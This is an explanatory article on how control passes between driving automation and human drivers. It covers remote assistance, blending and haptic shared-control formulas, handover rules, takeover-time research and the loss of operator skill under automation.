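The remote helper understands what is going on when the car does not, and doesn't have to react within a second because the car can wait for the answer. A delayed video signal or a slow reply usually just makes the car wait longer. In remote driving, however, the distant person steers and brakes, so they need to be as ready as any other driver. Some Chinese cities allow for remote driving. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, notes that a law in Chongqing expressly includes takeover by a remote safety officer.

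Remote assistance breaks down when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, Waymo's cars came to dark traffic lights during a large power cut in San Francisco. The software could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm this. Waymo later said the surge of requests caused delays, and cars stood still at junctions in already congested traffic. Staffing rules address part of this problem. Shanghai's new measures for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, but allow one officer to cover up to three cars with approval. If a driverless car is stuck, the company must send somebody within 15 minutes.

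### What manufacturers have done

Carmakers have found it hard to sell cars that keep driving until the person is ready to take over. Mercedes has dropped its Level 3 system, which worked at up to 95 km/h on German motorways. BMW has also set Level 3 aside for now, after selling a system in its 7 Series for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

Cost is a more likely explanation for both decisions than safety, and neither is evidence that Level 3 is unsafe. To stop safely without the driver, a car needs backup steering and braking and enough sensors to keep driving when one fails. At first, owners could use this equipment only in slow traffic on certain roads. A Level 2 system can work on far more roads with less equipment because the driver is the backup. The market has therefore favoured Level 2, which depends more on the driver's readiness.

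Volkswagen is testing in China, and other companies are also going ahead. GM announced in October 2025 that it would let drivers of the Cadillac Escalade IQ take their eyes off the road, starting in 2028. 蔺 reports that two Level 3 models received conditional approval in China in 2025, and quotes Ji Xuehong, an automotive researcher at North China University of Technology, who expects large-scale use of Level 3 by 2027.

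### Carrying on with the wrong goal

Critics answer that automation can work reliably and still do the wrong thing. The autopilot of Flight 965 was working correctly when it turned the aircraft towards a beacon near Bogotá. Keeping it on would not have helped the crew, because it was following an instruction they had entered by mistake. Similarly, a car that holds its lane well will carry a driver past an exit the driver has just decided to take.

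Proponents reply that the automation can drop the old goal without being given the new one. Making a controlled stop or staying in lane for another ten seconds is acceptable under almost any plan. Missing an exit delays the driver by some minutes, but an unready driver who swerves to make it may cause a fatal crash.

Regulation 157 applies this reasoning to one common sign of a new goal, the driver switching on the indicator. The car must then issue a takeover request, and it keeps driving while it waits, without inferring which exit or lane the driver wants. A driver who indicates 1 km before an exit has enough time to take over and still make the turn. If the driver does nothing, the car starts bringing itself to a stop after at least ten seconds. So when the goal changes, the regulation keeps assistance on only until the driver takes over or the car stops.

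The reply also depends on the automation correctly identifying which state is safe. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the next month because their software could attempt to pull over when the cars should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually the safer choice, but a person standing beside the car would have known at once that it was dangerous in this case.

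Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so their safe state has to be a flight path. For Flight 965, it was a climb above the mountains, which would have been right whichever runway the crew wanted. Airliners' terrain systems only give a warning, but since 2014 the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. It rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving at least a dozen pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

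## The case for reducing assistance in steps

A driver who has just put down a phone may know where the car should go before being able to steer it there smoothly. Suspending assistance gives that driver full control too early, while keeping it on makes no use of what the driver knows. Supporters of gradual reduction would start transferring control at once and finish several seconds later. At first the driver's input has little effect on the car, so a clumsy movement does limited harm. The automation's influence then decreases as the driver's steering improves.

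Drivers can need up to 15 seconds to steady the car, so an instant switch can leave them with full control for more than ten seconds before they can use it well. Like the case for keeping assistance on, this argument is weaker after a sensor failure, because a gradual transfer lets the faulty input affect the car for longer.

### Blending two inputs

The basic formula is the one introduced at the start, written here in terms of the driver's share of control, *a*, which rises from 0 to 1:

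$$u = a\,u_{\text{person}} + (1 - a)\,u_{\text{auto}}$$

Suppose the driver turns the wheel 20° to the left to pass a stopped car, and the automation has calculated a turn of 10° in the same direction. At *a* = 0.3 the car steers 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13° to the left. At *a* = 0.7 it steers 17°. Either angle will take it past the stopped car if there is enough room.

Now suppose the automation is still following the old lane and steers 10° to the right to return to its centre. At *a* = 0.3 the result is 6 − 7 = −1, so the car steers 1° to the right while the driver is turning left. At *a* = 0.7 it steers 11° to the left, just over half the driver's input. The two inputs cancel out when *a* is one third.

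Blending can turn two good plans into a bad one. If the driver steers 20° left around the stopped car and the automation steers 20° right, the driver's car goes straight toward it at *a* = 0.5. The formula therefore works best when the driver and the automation are steering along the same path and differ only in how well they steer, which may not be the case when the driver's goal has just changed.

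### Sharing control through the steering wheel

A computer can read both inputs and then apply the formula, but the front wheels then no longer follow the steering wheel exactly. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call this "mixed-input" control and argue against it. Drivers cannot easily tell what the automation is contributing, so they don't know when or how to disagree. As the shares change, the car also responds differently to the same steering movement. In the example, the driver's 20° turn contributes 6° at first and 14° later. Abbink and colleagues expect this to weaken drivers' sense of how the car handles, which they would need if the automation failed.

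They prefer haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor both apply forces to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position alone determines where the car goes. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the automation's chosen angle. A stiffer spring gives the automation more authority, but the driver struggles to overrule a spring that is too stiff and gets little help from one that is too weak.

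The blending formula still describes the result approximately. The driver's arms also act somewhat like a spring, pulling towards the angle the driver wants. If we ignore the wheel's own resistance, it settles where the two pulls balance, and the driver's share is

$$a = \frac{k_{\text{person}}}{k_{\text{person}} + k_{\text{auto}}}$$

where each *k* is a stiffness. With 3 N·m/rad for the driver and 7 for the automation, *a* is 0.3. Lowering the automation's stiffness to 1.3 raises *a* to 0.7. But a driver who tenses up and reaches 7 N·m/rad raises *a* to 0.5 without any change in the automation. With haptic control, then, the designer sets only part of the share, and the driver can take more by gripping harder.

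Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a controller of this kind called the Four-Design-Choice Architecture. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, a master's thesis, describes its four settings:

- The reference path is the line that the automation steers along.
- The strength of support determines how much of the torque needed to follow that path the motor supplies in advance. At 0% the driver gets no such help, and at 100% the car steers itself.
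- The strength of feedback determines how hard the motor corrects the car once it has left the path or is pointing the wrong way.
- The level of authority is the stiffness of the wheel around the automation's chosen angle.

Advance support matters because drivers tend to dislike assistance that only corrects them. Ghys (2020), in *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control*, cites research in which drivers experienced corrective torques as punishing. In that research, the Delft controller reduced conflict between driver and motor by a factor of 2.3 compared with designs that only correct. Most controllers follow the centre of the lane, but people tend to cut bends in their own ways, and Ghys found less conflict when the controller's reference path matched the individual driver's.

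In van Dintel's handover design, the car drives itself with support at 100% and high stiffness until the driver applies more than 2 N·m of torque to the steering wheel or presses the brake. Speed control then passes to the driver immediately, while the steering drops to a cooperative setting. The driver can stay in that setting, return to automated driving, or press a button to end the assistance. If the car is about to cross a lane line, the controller treats this as the start of a lane change and switches to a reference path that always takes four seconds to reach the next lane. A driver with a five-second time budget who spends two seconds reacting will therefore reach the obstacle before the guided lane change is complete.

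### Rules for transferring control

A widely used classification of handovers dates from 2015. Walch, Lange and colleagues, in *Autonomous Driving*, distinguish four types:

- In an immediate handover, the driver gets full control at once, for example on grasping the wheel.
- A stepwise handover transfers speed control and then steering, or the reverse.
- During a driver-monitored handover, the driver holds the wheel and feels what the automation is doing while a countdown runs, and then takes over.
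- After a system-monitored handover, the driver has control, but for a while the automation can adjust an unsafe input, such as braking so hard that the car behind would run into it.

None of these is a continuous fade. In the driver-monitored type, *a* stays at 0 until a countdown ends, which gives the driver time to prepare. The system-monitored type sets *a* to 1 at once and adds a safety net. Walch and colleagues suggest combining the types, but they built and tested only the immediate one, with 30 people in a simulator. Only about a third of the participants said they had tried to take in the traffic scene before intervening. Walch and colleagues therefore questioned whether grasping the wheel should trigger the transfer, and recommended testing the system-monitored type. Maggi (2022) later studied handovers that left drivers with different amounts of steering assistance.

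Other designers treat *a* as a curve. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) compares six rules for a five-second transfer. The table adds a stepwise handover to these six and shows the driver's share of the steering under each. The S-shaped figures use a steepness of 10 and the exponential figures use a rate of 3, both chosen for illustration.

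| Rule | After 1 s | After 2.5 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise (speed at once, steering after 3 s) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear in time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| S-shaped | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Adapted to the driver's error | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |

The adaptive rule is the one that Shehmar and colleagues propose:

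$$a = 1 - \min(0.5 + k_1 e_y + k_2 e_\psi,\ 1)$$

Here *e*<sub>y</sub> is the car's distance from the reference path, *e*<sub>ψ</sub> is the error in its heading, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are constants. A driver who follows the path perfectly gets a share of 0.5, and the share falls as the errors grow. At the end of the transfer, the share must therefore jump from 0.5 or less to 1, which is a large step for a method meant to avoid abrupt switches.

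Shehmar and colleagues apply *a* indirectly, using a game theory model in which the driver and the automation are players. Each player is penalized for deviation from the path and for its own steering effort. As *a* rises, the penalty for deviation increases for the driver and decreases for the automation. The steering torques at each moment form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only its own torque.

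In simulated lane changes at 120 km/h, the immediate rule produced the largest total error. In a double lane change, equal shares reduced the error by 10.64%, and the adaptive rule reduced it by a further 14.44%. These results come only from computer simulation. Shehmar and colleagues fitted a driver model to each of ten people who drove a set path in a driving simulator, but none of the drivers experienced a transfer of control.

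The simulation also favours gradual transfer in several ways. The driver models are based on people who were already driving, so they don't represent somebody who has just looked up from a film. The driver and the automation follow the same reference path, so their goals never conflict. The total error includes the driver's steering angle, so a rule that leaves more work to the automation tends to score better. A real car can reduce its own effort to stay on the path, but it can't set how much the driver cares about staying on it. The results make the adaptive rule worth testing on people, which Shehmar and colleagues plan to do next.

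*Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is about speed instead of steering. In cooperative cruise control, cars exchange data by radio and can follow one another only half a second apart, which is 14 m at 100 km/h. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway may find that gap frightening and brake hard, endangering the cars behind. Wang and colleagues blend the driver's acceleration command with the automation's, using the formula above. The automation chooses its command partly by predicting how the driver will react to it.

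Wang and colleagues compare handing control to the driver immediately, holding the driver's share at 30%, and raising it linearly. Both forms of sharing removed the hard braking at the start. Disturbances shrank as they passed back along the line of cars when the driver's share was below 32.7%, and grew when it was above that. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the share below 30% until the gap is large enough. A linear transfer lasting ten seconds would pass 30% after three seconds, whether or not the gap had opened, so basing the transfer on the gap looks safer than basing it on elapsed time. These results also come only from computer simulation, with a mathematical model as the driver.

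At least one adaptive rule has been tested in a real car. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that limits the driver's share of control to 30%, 60%, or 90 to 100%, depending on readiness. A camera system judges attention from posture, gaze and blinking, and the controller estimates how tense the driver's arms are from their stiffness. The driver gets full control only after supplying, for 1.5 seconds, 90 to 100% of the torque needed to follow the automation's path. In the trial, 26 drivers at 36 km/h reached stable steering sooner with this rule than when the automation's torque faded at a fixed rate. The trial did not include emergencies.

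The rule does not work well on straight roads, because the required torque is close to zero and the driver's fraction of it means little. Lv and colleagues suggest checking instead that the driver is holding the wheel steady near its central position.

Both adaptive rules have a more serious problem when the driver's goal changes. They measure skill by how closely the driver follows the automation's path, so a driver who steers towards a newly chosen exit appears unskilled. If *k*<sub>1</sub> in the rule of Shehmar and colleagues were 0.2 per metre, a driver whose car was 2.5 m from the old path would have no share of control. In the design by Lv and colleagues, the automation makes up any difference between the driver's torque and the torque its own path requires, so until the transfer is complete, the car follows the automation's path and the driver is in effect practising. This is reasonable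 for a driver who is slow to recover, but it withholds control from one who is ready and wants to go elsewhere.

### Conflict and responsibility

Critics object that splitting authority invites conflict and makes it unclear who is responsible. If the driver steers left but the blended steering turns the car 1° to the right, into another vehicle, either the driver or the system could be blamed. Walch and colleagues ask who is liable for a crash during the transition but do not answer the question.

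There is also evidence of conflict between drivers and automation. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers had to leave their path to avoid objects, and hit more of them with lane-keeping guidance than without it. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied 24 drivers in a simulator and found that the more the driver's torque opposed the automation's, the less the driver felt understood by the car. They also compared shared control with traded control, in which the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver applied a small torque. They found no clear difference in conflict, so traded control may not avoid the problem. They recommend allocating authority clearly and giving drivers better signals of what the automation is about to do.

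Designers of haptic systems reply that the forces on the wheel are such a signal. A driver who feels the wheel pull right knows immediately that the automation is steering right, without looking at a screen. The automation can also measure how hard and in which direction the driver is pushing. Abbink and colleagues compare this with riding a horse. On a loose rein, the horse chooses most of the path and the rider feels what it is doing. The rider tightens the reins to take a particular path. They would also keep the motor's force low enough that the driver can always override it.

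The automation can use the driver's force to change its plan. In one design that Abbink and colleagues describe, a driver who pushes against the lane-keeping force feels the car go over a slight "hill", after which the guidance leads into the next lane. Using the indicator makes the hill less steep. Another design is for an obstacle that the driver and the automation might try to pass on opposite sides. The wheel becomes less stiff around the straight-ahead position, or even pushes away from it. This avoids the averaging problem because the motor helps to steer to one side only after the driver has chosen it.

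The reply is fairly convincing on conflict, although Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that drivers sometimes still fought the system and that its long-term effects on skill and reliance were largely unstudied. A force also shows the driver which way to steer but not why. A pull to the right could mean that a car is in the left blind spot, or only that the automation is still following the old route, and the driver may have to look to find out which.

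The reply does less to settle who is responsible. Letting the driver overpower the motor gives the driver final control over the steering, but an unready driver may not use it in time. If responsibility stays with the automation until the transfer is complete, then late in the transfer its manufacturer will be answerable for steering done mostly by the driver.

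## How long a person needs to regain control

How well each of the three options works depends on how soon the person can take over driving. If almost everyone can do so safely within a few seconds, suspending assistance after a short warning has little downside. If some people need half a minute, suspending it that soon will sometimes leave the car without a competent driver, and a gradual transfer lasting five seconds will end too early for them.

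### Takeover times in 129 experiments

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which 4,556 people took over from automation, starting with their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

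The shortest and longest average times come from very different tasks. Participants took an average of 0.87 seconds in an experiment where they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another where they had a 60-second countdown. The overall mean therefore predicts any particular takeover poorly, and the results on what makes takeovers quicker or slower are more useful.

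Zhang and colleagues used three methods. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. Such comparisons isolate the cause, but no question had more than 17 of them. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with the 520 averages. This uses far more data, but experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. Studies with better simulators, for instance, tended to have older participants. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the other features constant and letting each experiment have its own baseline.

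The table gives the change in average takeover time from the paired comparisons and from the model. The model's figures are relative to a common laboratory condition in which the average takeover time is 2.15 seconds. In that condition, a Level 3 car makes an audible request in an urgent situation while the driver is doing a visual task with both hands free.

| Change | Paired comparisons | Statistical model |
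|---|---|---|
| More time, or a less urgent situation | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic that affects the manoeuvre | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not included |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover more than looking at one. Moving an arm back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over, separately from any mental effort involved in switching tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

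Laboratory averages may understate how long drivers need on the road. Participants regained control about a second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The owner of a Level 3 car who gets an unexpected request once every few months probably resembles a participant on the first attempt.

Age had no clear effect, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

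### What kind of alert helps

A purely visual request is a poor choice because somebody watching a film can miss it. Adding sound or vibration cuts the average time by 1.41 seconds in each case, although five or fewer experiments tested this. Once a request includes either one, further refinements make little difference. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Yoon and colleagues that tried seven combinations of light, sound and vibration. The averages ranged from 1.88 to 2.56 seconds, a gap smaller than the standard deviation within any single condition.

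Zhang and colleagues favor preparing and training drivers over inventing new alerts, but work on new alerts has continued. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added a peppermint scent to the alarm. Technical problems left them with 33 of 54 planned trials, from 18 people. When the experimenter's cue to release the scent came three seconds before the alarm, participants recalled smelling it in only two of eight trials. There were too few trials to show whether scent helps.

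Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later conducted a meta-analysis of 51 studies. In the results published by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, takeover requests shortened takeover time by 64.7%, head-up displays by 14.8%, and each step up in traffic volume by 10.8%. Each additional lane lengthened takeover time by 14.2%, each extra second of time budget by 1.8%, and urgent requests by 36.7%.

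Several of these figures conflict with the earlier ones. 1.8% of the 2.72-second average is only 0.05 seconds, whereas the paired comparisons found a difference of 1.35 seconds between short and long time budgets. The effects of traffic and urgency are also in the opposite direction from those reported earlier. Differences in coding may explain part of this, since an urgent-sounding request is different from an urgent situation. Sekadakis and Yannis also used meta-regression, which compares results from different studies, so other differences between those studies can affect its estimates. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable evidence of cause, and they indicate that people respond faster when they have less time.

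### Why people respond faster with less time

Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found these averages for the four most common time budgets.

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers given seven seconds took 1.9 seconds longer to act than drivers given three, so they still had 2.1 more seconds left when they acted.

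Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction between ability and motivation that Heikki Summala drew in a review of braking. Drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. Takeover time in a relaxed situation therefore mostly reflects what people choose to do, and they might act much sooner if they had to.

Drivers also brake according to how fast a gap is closing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, fitted a formula to 822 real takeovers from Level 2 systems in which the car was catching up with the one in front. Leaving out a delay of about a third of a second, it is

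$$\text{braking} = 3.21\, v^{0.74}\, s^{-0.22}\,\frac{c}{s}$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *s* is the gap and *c* is the closing speed, in metres and seconds. The ratio *c*/*s* is called looming. For a car travelling at 100 km/h and closing at 10 m/s, the formula gives braking of 1.8 m/s² at a gap of 80 m and 4.2 m/s² at 40 m. Wang and Zhou chose a formula in which braking is proportional to looming, so the fit does not prove that drivers use this cue. It does predict their speed and spacing over the next five seconds fairly well.

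Drivers do not always take longer to regain control when they have more time. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, Clark and Feng found average takeover times of 2.07 seconds with a 4.5-second budget and 1.91 seconds with a 7.5-second budget. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and found averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. On this evidence, nearly all the time a driver gets beyond about ten seconds is safety margin.

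A longer time budget can thus increase the average takeover time while making the takeover safer, so Zhang and colleagues argue that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average. They recommend giving drivers more time through longer-range sensors or radio links between vehicles.

### A fast response can be a poor one

In the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over responded in 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds responded in 2.89. The five-second group braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Across studies, Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more variation in lane position, and a moderate increase in crashes.

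Quick responses are correlated with crashes, so a manufacturer cannot show that a handover is safe by reporting short takeover times. But urgent situations produce both, so the two would be correlated even if responding quickly did no harm. The correlation therefore does not mean that a driver with four seconds left should delay responding in order to think.

Takeover quality is harder to measure. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in use and no agreed standard. One common indicator is the smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre, where a higher value counts as better. But a driver can achieve a high value by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable.

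The danger can also go on increasing after the driver has acted. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the following five seconds than at any point in the preceding five. The reason lies in how the time to collision, *TTC* = *s*/*c*, changes from moment to moment:

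$$\frac{d\,TTC}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Let *b* be how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. The time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. With a gap *s* of 40 m and a closing speed *c* of 10 m/s, that threshold is 2.5 m/s². A driver who brakes 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead has taken over, and has a recorded takeover time, but the time to collision is still falling.

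When a car is closing on another, the time to collision keeps falling until somebody brakes hard enough, so the later five seconds will usually contain the lower value. The 78.5% therefore doesn't measure bad driving. Half of these conflicts were over within about 2.1 seconds and three-quarters within five. This supports the rule in UN Regulation 157 that emergency braking must stay on after a takeover.

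### Steering and awareness of traffic

Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to make their first input. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed the driving of 37 people in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation held the car in the middle lane of a motorway at up to 70 mph and then switched off, either every six minutes or whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds after the switch-off. They then made a burst of corrections, and their steering settled 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off. At their average speed of about 32 m/s, the car travels 320 m in ten seconds and almost 1.3 km in 40.

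Drivers looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off on a regular schedule. When it switched off because they had looked away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road ahead, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

These times are far longer than the 2.72-second average, and longer than the 15 seconds that other studies give for steadying the car. One reason may be that nothing on the road required these drivers to act, so they could leave the wheel almost still while the car continued along its lane. Merat and colleagues also defined recovery as when the measurements stopped changing, and did not compare them with ordinary manual driving. The 40 seconds is therefore better understood as the time driving took to settle down than as a period when drivers could not cope.

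Drivers also regain awareness of traffic slowly. Liang and colleagues report that Gold and colleagues found low awareness among drivers given a seven-second time budget, even though these drivers had made an input by then.

*Getting the Driver back into the Loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) tested whether a much longer warning helps. Sixteen people sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a traffic jam at 40 mph. The car warned them either 5 or 50 seconds before handing over control. They could not take over early, which removed the usual complication of drivers choosing their own moment. In half the drives, they played Tetris on a tablet until the handover. The traffic cleared just before the automation switched off.

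Drivers reached motorway speed sooner after the 50-second warning than after the 5-second warning. They averaged 63.9 mph over the first minute, compared with 60.7 mph, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues interpret this as better awareness of the changed traffic. That is plausible, but speeding up sooner is not obviously safer, and drivers' gaze did not differ significantly between the two warnings.

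Surprisingly, after the short warning, drivers who had not been playing the game took up to 25 seconds to settle in their lane, while those who had been playing showed no such delay. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept people alert, or that drivers without it turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off. With 16 participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

These experiments suggest that the five-second fades in most gradual-transfer designs are too short to cover the whole recovery. They do not show that a 40-second fade would be better, because drivers in both experiments had no help with steering after the handover.

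### Why the slowest drivers matter most

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people either to read a newspaper or to monitor the automation, and to resume driving when prompted. Nothing on the road was urgent. Wang and Zhou report that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says the challenge for designers is "accommodating the full range of response times" instead of the mean or median.

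A design that suits the average driver can still fail for a large minority, because most people take over within a few seconds but a few take far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation of takeover time rise together (correlation 0.82), so anything that slows the average driver tends to delay the slowest drivers by more. In their model, holding a device raises the average by 26%, from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. If the spread grows in proportion, a driver who would have needed 8 seconds needs about 10.

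A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task in medium traffic had an average takeover time of *m* = 3.32 seconds and a standard deviation of *d* = 1.44 seconds. A log-normal distribution, a common choice for response times, with the same average and spread has

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{d^2}{m^2}\right) = 0.172, \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2} = 1.114$$

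Liang and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers had to make their first input at least four seconds before reaching the obstacle to keep collisions acceptably rare. Combining the results of the two experiments gives the share of drivers who would act too late.

| Time budget | Latest acceptable first input | Drivers who act later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 3 s | 51% |
| 10 s | 6 s | 5% |
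| 15 s | 11 s | 0.1% |

By this standard, the popular seven-second budget is too short for half of a young, undistracted group, even though their average takeover time is less than half that. The figures are only illustrative, since they come from two different experiments, and drivers with 15 seconds might take longer to act because they could. The curve also leaves out the worst cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Even so, a 0.1% rate of late responses would mean 1,000 in a million takeovers.

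Suspending assistance safely therefore takes a lot of road, since a car at 120 km/h travels 500 m in 15 seconds. If the car can keep driving and stop by itself, a driver who is slow to take over usually causes an unnecessary stop instead of a crash. The long tail of takeover times is a strong reason to keep assistance on until the driver is ready, provided the automation still works.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car adapt the time budget to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding a buffer. Experimenters have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer figure is rough because each experiment tested only a few budgets.

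They also expect outcomes to follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then declining because drivers find the wait inefficient or treat an early request as a false alarm. The case for the decline is weaker than that for the improvement, and it concerns comfort more than collisions. In one experiment, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15. The harder problem is that the car has to identify unusually slow drivers in advance, and Liang and colleagues class measurements of visual attention and mental state as still emerging.

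### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Participants in a simulator cannot get hurt, so they may take over more slowly than they would on the road. But most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, which makes them faster, and the average times leave out anyone who never responded, which lowers them further. Zhang and colleagues think that whatever lengthens or shortens takeover times in these experiments probably does the same in real driving, even where the number of seconds differs.

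Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. But the people in these cars were probably trained test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the times are weak evidence of how quickly somebody reading a newspaper would take over.

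Other researchers have studied takeover requests on test tracks and public roads, sometimes with a hidden human driver standing in for the automation. Wang and Zhou describe these studies as small and scripted. Their own collection is much larger, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. About two-thirds involve the car's factory system and the rest openpilot, an add-on driving system. Many of the recordings come from volunteers who use openpilot equipment and who may know more about automation than most drivers.

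Even this collection cannot provide a distribution of takeover times for Level 3 automation. The cars were at Level 2, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without a request, which left no starting point for timing their response. In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off.

Data on how long ordinary owners of Level 3 cars take to regain control would settle most of this. The data would need to cover drivers who never responded, and to show what each driver was doing when the request came and how close the car came to a collision afterwards. L3Pilot, a European trial of automated cars on public roads, has released processed indicators but not recordings of individual takeovers. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must store the time of each takeover request and each switch-off, so manufacturers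 could supply part of the data. Because Mercedes has withdrawn from Level 3, the best source may be the models on trial in China.

The amount of data needed depends on how rare a failure has to be. If *n* takeovers pass without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 fails to respond in time would therefore take about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from the slowest 1 in 100,000, and ruling out failures at that rate would take about 300,000 takeovers.

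## What people lose while automation does the work

Takeover times do not show how much of a driver's delay the automation caused, because someone driving by hand also needs a moment to notice a stopped car and brake. The effect of automation is the difference, in both speed and quality, between that driver's response and the response of someone who has been watching a film while the car drove itself. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes research from the 1970s and 1980s that made this kind of comparison with pilots. Compared with pilots who had kept manual control, those who had left control to automation were slower to notice that the system was responding differently and recovered less well.

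While automation does the work, people can lose attention to the task, understanding of the current situation, and skill. They can lose attention and understanding within minutes, whereas skill fades over months or years. An alarm can restore attention in seconds but can't restore skill, so the best way to handle a sudden change depends partly on which of these the person has lost.

### Leaving people the hard part

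The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out most of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to run the plant when it is hardest to run, with very little practice.

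Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshot and made the output swing around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and strength of each correction, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy correction. A driver who has hardly steered for months could similarly struggle to tell whether a burst tyre or their own steering is making the car sway.

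Knowledge of how a process behaves also fades without use, and people acquire it mainly by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Bainbridge's paper gives no measurements of how long the knowledge takes to fade.

Knowing how a plant works in general is different from knowing what it is doing now. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. They used that time to form predictions and provisional decisions that they could not have read off any single instrument. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation has to act without this preparation.

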